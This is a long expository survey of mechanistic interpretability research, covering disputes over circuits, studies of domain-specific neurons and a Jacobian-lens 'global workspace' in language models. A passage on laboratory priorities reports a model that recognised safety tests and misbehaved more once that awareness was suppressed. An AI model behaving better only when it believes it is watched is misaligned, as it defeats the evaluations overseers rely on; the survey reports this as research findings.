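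*Thinking Leakage* (2026) finds a similarly simple control in models that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. With long reasoning switched off, pushing Qwen3-8B away from a single direction cut its accuracy from 17.8% to 11.1% and shortened its responses by about a quarter. Pushing it the other way with the same strength raised accuracy by roughly twice as much. One direction can thus influence how much a model reasons on any subject, but the model may still use different parts to carry out the reasoning on different problems.

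## The dispute since 2025 over whether circuits are the right level

Steering a model along a single direction in its activations can change how much it reasons, even when nobody can list the parts that do the reasoning. Some researchers conclude from results like this that circuits are the wrong level for studying a network.

### Networks as complex systems

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied a month later with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They describe networks as complex systems, with many weak connections between huge numbers of components. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.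 They propose starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, as in representation engineering, which strengthens or suppresses a property such as honesty. They add that a real MRI scan shows active areas of the brain and can't trace a thought through individual neurons.

The comparison with weather is weaker than it sounds. Air molecules are nearly interchangeable, so an average such as temperature loses little that a forecaster needs. But training gives each neuron different weights, so averaging over neurons may lose a lot of information.

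The critics' better argument compares the size of a model with the length of an explanation. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording had made a similar argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that the code is much easier to understand than the trained network, and suggested that neuroscientists focus on how brains learn and develop.

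None of this depends on whether reasoning is isotropic. Looking up a digit in a table of a million random digits uses one entry and ignores the rest, so it is not holistic, yet the shortest description of the table is about 415 kilobytes. Any window in a city can change whether the number of lit windows is odd, but the rule for working that out fits on one line. So Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right about networks even if Fodor was wrong about thought, and vice versa.

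The length argument has two gaps. First, a short description can require an enormous amount of computation, so a short account of a model needn't yield a more efficient model. The rules of chess, plus an instruction to search every possible continuation, define perfect play in a page or two, but no computer could finish the search. Second, much of a terabyte file presumably stores facts such as the birthplaces of footballers, which nobody expects to compress. The argument needs to establish how long a description of the reasoning must be, and the size of the whole file doesn't show that.

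Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing on rare cases. A compressed explanation drops the exceptions first, and dangerous behaviour is often among them. But this objection applies even more strongly to representation engineering, since a single direction for honesty is a much shorter description than a circuit of 200 neurons.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor track record of interpretability research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components it found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The complaint about Chinchilla is fair, and the result resembles the partial failures of transfer that Rai, Geva and Yao later measured.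 The complaint about saliency maps isn't relevant to circuits, since the maps never identified any. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is the most direct reply. It is by Nick Cammarata, who worked on the first circuits in InceptionV1 and is now at Goodfire. His working hypothesis is that neurons were legible all along and that researchers had weak tools and badly designed networks. After making ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% had one main function and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

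He also withdraws a famous piece of evidence, the car feature that spread into dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had treated it as a case of superposition, but he now says that no later neuron uses that combination as input, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job and how far one looks into weak activations, as Cammarata admits. They also describe individual neurons, not the explanation built from them. A model with more than a million legible neurons could still need a very long explanation, so the length argument still holds, but without the suggestion that the parts themselves are meaningless.

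### Several circuits for one behaviour

Another worry is that circuits may be too easy to find. Suppose a small network has to give a positive output when exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on. Each switch is 1 when on and 0 when off, and the network has four neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(a + b)

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

n₃ = ReLU(a − b)

n₄ = ReLU(b − a)

Its output is n₁ − 2n₂ + n₃ + n₄.

| a | b | n₁ − 2n₂ | n₃ + n₄ | Output |
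|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons count the switches that are on and cancel the count if it reaches two. The other two compare the switches. Either pair alone gets every case right, so two researchers could report different circuits and different algorithms.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed how common it is for several explanations to fit the same network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place.

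Further tests can settle some of these cases. In the example, the answers stay intact when the researcher removes the first pair of neurons, so something else in the network must also produce them. The right explanation is then that the network solves the problem twice. Other cases are harder. If the test inputs never have both switches on, "at least one" and "exactly one" describe a neuron equally well, and researchers need new inputs to tell which is right. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether it only needs to predict the network's behaviour and let people change it.

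The finding doesn't support holism, because a dense mechanism would have no small faithful circuit, and these networks have many small faithful circuits. When a search can return any of several circuits, finding different ones for two prompts is only weak evidence that no general circuit exists.

### Maps that can fit anything

A researcher can also begin with an algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out. She needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. She then changes one variable, translates the change back into activations, and checks whether the network's answer changes the way the algorithm's does.

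The map may itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Suppose a network has memorised all 100 sums of two digits. It stores 4 and 7 as the code 47 and looks up the answer, 11. The researcher thinks that the network computes the last digit and the carry separately, and her map translates 47 as "last digit 1, carry 1". To test this, she sets the carry to 0. The map gives her a code with last digit 1 and carry 0, such as 10, which stands for 1 + 0. She puts this code into the network, and it answers 1, as she predicted, even though only her map computes the carry.

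In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a flexible enough map can align any network with any algorithm. They also aligned language models that had random weights with an algorithm for the task with Mary and John. The alignment passed the test on 100% of the cases, even though the models couldn't do the task.

The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations, which can't contain a table of carries. Researchers can also run controls. When Saha, Bergen and Khosla trained their linear maps on shuffled answers, the separation nearly vanished. But restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store their variables along directions. If a network stores something in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network has no separable parts.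 This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it means that any claim about parts depends on justifying the kind of map used.

### Explanatory optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, names an assumption behind the field. The "principle of explanatory optimism" is, roughly, that networks have explanations humans can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. Fodor's "First Law" is close to the opposite of this principle.

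One failed method can't refute the principle, because a better vocabulary might succeed where neurons or transcoder features did not. Anthropic's attribution graphs gave insight on about a quarter of prompts, which is compatible with either view. For a test that could refute the principle, researchers would have to choose one ability and limit the length of the explanation. They might write 10-, 100- and 1,000-page accounts of how a model judges legal arguments, and test how well each predicts the model's answers to new cases and the effects of ablations. If the 100-page account predicted these well, and nearly as well as the longest one, that would favour optimism about this ability. If every gain in accuracy required a proportional number of extra pages, until the explanation was about as long as the weights, optimism about it would be wrong.

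It would also count against the principle if AI systems wrote explanations that passed such tests but that no person could follow, even after serious study. But people can sometimes learn unfamiliar concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and four grandmasters got better at positions involving those concepts after studying examples.

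### Reading the state instead of the mechanism

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers sets the goal of finding out what a model thinks, perhaps without finding out how it thinks. He wants to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing that Dallas is in Texas or wanting to finish a task. His main challenge to the field is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. Existing tools can't do this. For example, a sparse autoencoder may show that features for Dallas and Texas are both active, but not that the model believes Dallas is in Texas.

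Chalmers does not require an algorithm, but he still requires evidence from inside the system when its own words may mislead. Fodor might have liked this proposal, since he defended explanations by belief and desire throughout his career. But it shares one of his problems. A list of everything a model believes would never end, so whoever builds the log has to decide which beliefs are relevant.

Anthropic has built something in this spirit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives a vector h from the residual stream and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the squared error

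‖h − ĥ‖²,

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect reconstruction, their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the description to make sense, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The team therefore asked another Claude model to write short notes imagining what a language model reading each text would be thinking about, and trained the copies on those notes first. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

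The descriptions helped the team find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. The team also repeated the carrot rhyme experiment. They edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and turned the difference between the two versions into a vector. Adding this vector changed the rhyme about half the time.

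The verbaliser is an extremely flexible map, so Sutter's problem applies here too. It may infer things that the vector doesn't contain, and it does invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The reconstructor partly protects against this, because deleting true claims from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The edited rhyme is better evidence, because the description's content affected what the model wrote.

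Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their method can't reveal the algorithms a model uses or how its representations combine across layers. That limitation may be acceptable for Fodor's question. Even if every belief affected every other while a model reached its conclusion, the conclusion might be easy to read afterwards. But it might not be if the state that matters is a balance of thousands of considerations, too many for a 500-token description to hold. The descriptions miss 20% to 40% of the variance, and nobody knows how much of the reasoning is in that part.

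### The laboratories change course

Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered the network that does modular addition, now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team has stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and now judges its work by results on practical tasks.

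The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and that work did a lot to change their minds. They had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly didn't. The autoencoders' reconstruction error also persisted. Backup components made ablation results harder to interpret, and newer models hold long conversations and use tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated. The first three problems bear on whether a network separates into parts that researchers can find. Even if it does, the fourth would make a full explanation laborious.

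Nanda, Engels and colleagues treat an experiment at Anthropic as a model of good work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in safety tests, but it had also become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of prompts to derive a direction for this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better. The experiment shows how to change the behaviour but not how the model works out that it is being tested. Nanda, Engels and colleagues no longer pursue that kind of explanation as a general aim, though they still form hypotheses about a model's internals and test them by intervention. They still regard full reverse-engineering as "one bet among several".

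Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully through their components. The team now gives more weight to work that should help safety within about 18 months, and to describing what he calls model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

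Part of Lindsey's reason is also an argument against studying behaviour alone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a method that relies on the model's sentences, as Bogdan and Macar's does, will miss more of its reasoning. Lindsey therefore still favours looking inside the model, but no longer gives priority to a complete account. He argues from urgency, whereas Nanda's team also cites disappointing progress. Only the disappointing progress is evidence about whether circuits can explain reasoning, and it is indirect evidence because slow progress has many possible causes. The same was true of the slow progress in psychology that Fodor cited.

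Researchers with pragmatic aims can still work with small parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected single neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, although Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended working from the top down for steering.

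## Whether different kinds of reasoning use different neurons

If researchers can tell what many neurons do, they can ask whether the neurons that help with arithmetic also help with grammar, or with guessing how somebody feels. It would make sense to look for one circuit for general reasoning if the same neurons did the reasoning on every subject. But if each subject had its own neurons, "general reasoning" would be a name for several abilities that researchers would have to explain separately.

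### Parts shared between tasks

In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber looked for the weights that a trained network needs for each of its functions. They did this by learning which weights they could switch off without losing the function. Networks often failed to reuse their parts. For example, a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers largely learned addition twice.

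Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found much more reuse in 2023. They compared the Mary and John task to one in which GPT-2 medium reads about several coloured objects and names the colour of one. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. When the team adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This may not conflict with Csordás's result, since those networks learned only a few narrow tasks, and varied training seems to favour general mechanisms.

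Shared parts also make it hard to separate one skill from the rest of a model. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Eric Michaud and colleagues tried to make small specialist models by pruning general ones. They found that a skill often doesn't correspond neatly to any set of components they could keep or remove.

### A test borrowed from brain scanning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They then zeroed the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words. Models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" then produced gibberish (one repeated "fool" over and over),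 while zeroing the same number of random units did little harm.

For reasoning, the team compared hard sums with easy ones, as neuroscientists do to find the brain's multiple-demand network. For social reasoning, they compared stories about people with false beliefs to stories about outdated photographs. These comparisons worked much less well, with only three of ten models showing signs of specialised units for reasoning and four of ten for social reasoning.

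In a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the selected units did no more damage than removing control units. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the *least* active units did the most damage. Removing the units selected with sums hurt social reasoning more than removing those selected with stories about beliefs.

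The test is too crude to show that reasoning has no separate parts in these models, though the result might mean that. The units were coordinates of the residual stream, and there is little reason to expect each coordinate to represent one feature. The social comparison used only ten stories of each kind. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, add that some units are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A comparison of activity tends to select these outliers, and zeroing them can severely damage a model's performance on any task. Their objection therefore also weakens the apparently clear result for language.

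A later paper, *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), tries to make the comparison stricter with a version that tests several contrasts together instead of pooling all the examples. The paper reports evidence that models integrate reasoning about other minds with working out what a speaker means.

### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead. They ran five models, each with two to eight billion parameters, on ten main tasks. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five tested its use, such as naming a country's capital or completing the sentence about Mary and John. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

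Overlap here is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median was 0.15 between two tasks about form, 0.11 between two about use, and 0.11 between one of each. With overlaps this low, there was no sign of a single grammar system, let alone a single reasoning system. A circuit for arithmetic did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for choosing a later year, although both tasks involve numbers.

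Every circuit included all the model's MLPs, but this doesn't establish a general mechanism. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks could use the same MLP without using any of the same neurons. Examining smaller units can also reveal sharing that larger circuits obscure. For instance, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports common units for several kinds of grammatical agreement.

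The groups looked more distinct when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between tasks about form and 0.14 between tasks about use, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on which group's circuits were run on the other's tasks. All of these scores are low. But a circuit can fail on a new task because it lacks one essential connection, so a score of 0.14 doesn't mean two mechanisms are 86% different.

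### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The largest study of this question separates kinds of reasoning from each other as well as from language. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They matched each domain to a network in the human brain.

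Every task consists of paired prompts with different answers. In one pair, Ali has just won a competition in the first prompt and just lost it in the second, and the model must say how Ali feels. Patching activity from one prompt into the other, one neuron at a time, would show which neurons matter, but it would take millions of runs per pair because each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons.

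They used attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect of every patch at once. The score of a neuron is

attribution = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the original answer changes for each small increase in the neuron's activity. Calculating it takes one backward pass through the model for all the neurons together. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, which is only approximately true. These numbers are invented:

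| What the neuron responds to | "Won" | "Lost" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The word "won" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any question about feelings | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The neuron for success scores highly because its activity differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The activity of the neuron for the word "won" also differs between the prompts, but it has no effect on the answer. The neuron for questions about feelings could affect the answer, but it is equally active on both prompts.

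For each task, Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token before the answer, added them up over all the pairs, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They then compared the tasks' lists using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

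Next, they tested whether the neurons affect the models' answers. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons for another task and set their activity to what it would have been on the alternative prompt. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the results by domain. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost after the team altered that domain's neurons.

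| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within | Overlap across | Lost within | Lost across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, because the 20 formal tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Several formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant. Still, the overall pattern held in all six models.

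### Whether the pattern comes from the wording

Physics questions mention objects and materials, while questions about social life mention people, so the differences in neurons might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They tried four measures of similarity. The best, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, produced groups that matched the domains with a score of 0.39, half the score for neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, though this effect was much smaller after adjusting for sentence meaning than for any of the other three measures.

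They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which handles the vocabulary but can't do most of the tasks. It got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time for language, but no more than 9% of the time in any other domain, because it tended to give the same answer to both. Its neurons separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers conclude that the separation appears only in models that can do the tasks.

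That is reasonable evidence against the simplest worry about vocabulary, but GPT-2 is a poor control in other ways. It has fewer than 37,000 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, and overlaps between such short lists are noisy. A better control would follow one large model through training and check whether different tasks come to use different neurons as the model learns to solve them.

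The controls also compare prompts but not answers. At the last token, many neurons promote particular kinds of word, like the neurons in Llama that raise the logits of numbers in a certain range. Neurons that promote numbers would help with most sums, and neurons that promote words like "joyful" would help with most questions about emotions, even if the same mechanism did the reasoning in both. But the formal tasks also include code that outputs words and yes-or-no questions about syllogisms, so similar answers probably don't explain the whole pattern. Comparing tasks from different domains with the same possible answers would show how much of the pattern similar answers explain.

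### How separate the domains are

The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of neurons. If two lists have 1,000 neurons each and share *s* of them, the two lists together contain 2,000 − *s* different neurons, so

Jaccard overlap = s / (2,000 − s).

An overlap of 12.9% means about 228 shared neurons, and 3.0% means about 58. Two lists of 1,000 neurons drawn at random from a million would share about one.

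So the top-ranked neurons are largely different across domains, but tasks in different domains still share far more of them than chance would produce. Even within a domain, less than a quarter of one task's top neurons are also on the other task's list. A domain could still have a general circuit despite this small overlap. The roughly 228 shared neurons may account for much of the performance on both tasks, since altering one task's neurons did so much harm to others in the same domain. Some of the remaining neurons may also have just missed the cut-off for one of the tasks.

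The separation shrinks as the lists get longer. With the top 5% of neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 25% of their lists and two tasks in different domains share about 19%, compared with 5% by chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, altering these longer lists lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Han and colleagues describe the additional neurons as less specialised and shared across tasks. These neurons are at least as relevant as the top-ranked ones to whether models have general machinery.

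It is also uncertain how much the models need the top neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, giving the formal neurons their activity from the alternative prompt lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but giving them their average activity lowered it by only 8.0. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. The alternative activity pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas the average mostly removes information. So changing these neurons can cause errors, but the model can usually do without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information.

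The team set the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero and had Qwen write a longer answer about a rubber band left in a hot car. Without the language neurons, Qwen made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right, and without the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. This is an example of a double dissociation, though on only one question.

Han and colleagues call the models modular because different neurons specialise in different subjects, but this doesn't make the domains modules in Fodor's sense, which must also be encapsulated. The specialised neurons are in the same layers and read from the same residual stream, so a neuron for physical reasoning could respond to anything the model has written there about people or grammar. A model could therefore use different neurons for different subjects even if each neuron has access to information about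 other subjects.

### What the subtraction removes

A more serious problem for the question of general reasoning is that the method can miss activity common to both prompts in a pair. A model might have a general system that tracks the question, stores the premises and compares the possible answers. Both prompts would need this system, and much of its activity may be the same on both. The subtraction would then give it a score near zero, as with the neuron for questions about feelings in the invented example.

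The logic tasks show how comparing two prompts can cancel out the reasoning they share. One prompt gives three premises: if farmers are proud then they are smart, if they are smart then they are bold, and farmers are proud. The question is which of two conclusions is right. The alternative prompt has the same premises, but the question is which conclusion is wrong. Both questions require the model to infer that farmers are bold. Neurons that represent this conclusion equally on both prompts score zero, while neurons that respond to the change from "right" to "wrong" can score highly. Three of the four logic tasks use this kind of swap, and some of the physical tasks use a similar one, such as changing the question from which object is easier to stack to which is harder.

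The main ablation also cannot detect a neuron that is equally active on both prompts, because it only replaces the neuron's activity with its activity from the alternative prompt. Zero and mean ablation could detect such a neuron, but Han and colleagues used them only on neurons that the subtraction had selected. Their other checks vary the cut-off, the model and the measure of wording, but all start from the same score. So the study provides good evidence that models have some specialised neurons, but little evidence that they lack a general system.

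This gap matters more because Han and colleagues match formal reasoning to the brain's multiple-demand network, which responds to difficulty in many kinds of task, not only formal ones. Their paired prompts are about equally hard, so comparing them would miss a part of the model that was simply more active on difficult problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard and easy sums, which was better suited to finding such a part, though their way of selecting and removing units was worse.

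The study also leaves out attention heads, which are the best candidates so far for general mechanisms. Some heads in Llama pick out the list items that meet a condition, and other heads apply an abstract pattern to new tokens. Two tasks could depend on the same heads and then use different neurons to turn the result into a number or an emotion.

Neurons may also be the wrong units for measuring separation, since Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces in networks whose neurons looked thoroughly mixed. Counting neurons could therefore understate how separate the domains are, while leaving out the attention heads could overstate it.

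Researchers could look for a general system by finding neurons and heads that are active on both prompts in many domains, then replacing their activity with its average over ordinary text. If this damaged all three kinds of reasoning but left the model's grammar intact, it would be evidence for a general system that the subtraction had missed. If it damaged everything, these neurons and heads might only be doing something basic, such as reading the prompt.

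### Problems that cross domains

Nearly all the tasks need one short answer and one main kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues' own example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel is a better example of general thought. The reader may have to rule out suspects, guess at motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. Fodor's claim was about cases like this. Finding separate neurons for each kind of reasoning doesn't explain how the model combines the different kinds.

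Chandra and colleagues show how specialised systems could work together in principle. They model an experiment in which somebody jumps while crossing a space the viewer can't see, and the viewer infers that there is probably a wall there. The inference requires both physics (walls are solid) and psychology (people don't usually make an effort for no reason). The team connected memo, their language for reasoning about minds, to a physics simulator that other programmers had built without memo in mind. The simulator worked out where each movement would take the jumper, and the memo program worked out which movement a sensible person would choose. Together they inferred the wall, although neither system contained the other's theory.

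Chandra and colleagues also used a language model to choose which systems a problem needed and what information to give them. For a question about what a traveller believed, the model gathered facts about universities and transport and wrote a memo program, but for one only about driving times it wrote ordinary code. This is a reasonable sketch of how a human mind might be organised, but it can't explain how a language model does the same thing, because the step that chooses what is relevant happens inside a language model. Han's paired prompts are poorly suited to finding that step, since both prompts in a pair call for the same kind of reasoning.

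## A shared workspace inside language models

Global workspace theory describes how specialised systems could work together on a problem that crosses domains, such as the detective novel. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988 to explain how conscious processing in the brain differs from unconscious processing, and he later used it to answer Fodor.

### Specialists that judge their own relevance

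According to the theory, many specialist processes work at the same time, each on its own kind of problem. They compete to put information into a shared workspace that holds very little at once. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to all the specialists, which respond with new candidates for the workspace.

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) first argue that no one has shown unencapsulated thought to be too slow. If a memory stores a billion items in a balanced, sorted tree, finding one takes about 30 steps, because each step rules out half of what remains. They suspect that Fodor was imagining a single central process that examines beliefs one at a time, like the robot in a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The robot has to fetch something from a room containing a bomb, which explodes while the robot is still listing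 the facts it has decided to ignore.

To recognize that an inkblot resembles an elephant, a central process would check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In their alternative, a workspace system, one specialist is always checking for elephants and responds as soon as the blot appears. In a footnote, they suggest that a program could choose between specialists by having each one rate its own relevance and picking the highest rating.

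Shanahan and Baars also point to computer models of analogy, Fodor's example of a process that nobody understood. In a model called MAC/FAC, a quick test compares the current problem with every stored case in parallel, and a more thorough test examines the few that pass. With enough parallel hardware, the time these comparisons take depends on how complicated the cases are and hardly at all on their number.

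This answers the worry about time well, and it explains how a process with a small capacity can draw on everything a person knows. It is less convincing about relevance. An inkblot can suggest an elephant by resembling one, but fossils don't resemble the Sun, so someone has to reason through several steps before they seem relevant to it. Shanahan and Baars accept that a relevant belief may be hidden among the consequences of other beliefs, with no obvious sign that it is relevant. They set this difficulty aside, partly because people often miss such consequences. But Fodor was impressed by the cases where people do sometimes find them.

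### Finding what a model is ready to say

Some researchers have built workspaces into neural networks. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes several, including a proposal to connect separately trained vision and language networks. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic reported that something similar had formed in its Claude models without anyone designing it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. They looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

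They call their tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each output of a process changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the stream h at one layer and position t, and the output is the stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. The team averaged this table over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

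To read a vector h, they multiply it by J and then treat the result as if it had come from the model's final layer:

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector and U turns it into a logit for every token.

The averaging is there to separate what a direction stands for from what the model does with it on one prompt. Suppose that strengthening a certain direction raises the logits of three words by these invented amounts:

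| Subject of the prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weaving | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Phobias | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On the prompt about legs, the direction mainly promotes "eight". Only the average suggests that it represents spiders.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the two methods on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" appears only after layer 26 with the logit lens, while "Spiders" appears at layer 21 with the J-lens and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24.

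### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one could probably build any activation from enough of these vectors, which would be uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

In a plane with three such vectors and a limit of one at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. Any other point is the sum of its J-space component, which is the nearest point on any of the rays, and a remainder. The J-space is therefore not a subspace, although at least one early reader assumed it was, according to a comment in the forum discussion *A global workspace in language models*.

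The limit of 25 vectors has some basis in the model. The team added vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one helped less than a random direction would, which in the middle layers typically happened at around 25. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained, so they leave out most of what the stream carries.

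Several of the 25 vectors can belong to the same thought. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the word "shark", its J-space contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When it was given a long list of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of the words the model had read at any point, counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two at any single layer. When every word on the list was an animal, nearly all the animals were present after the first few words, including ones the model hadn't read yet. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

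The contents look like a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. In earlier layers the readings are mostly noise, and in later layers they just predict the next token.

### Swapping one thought for another

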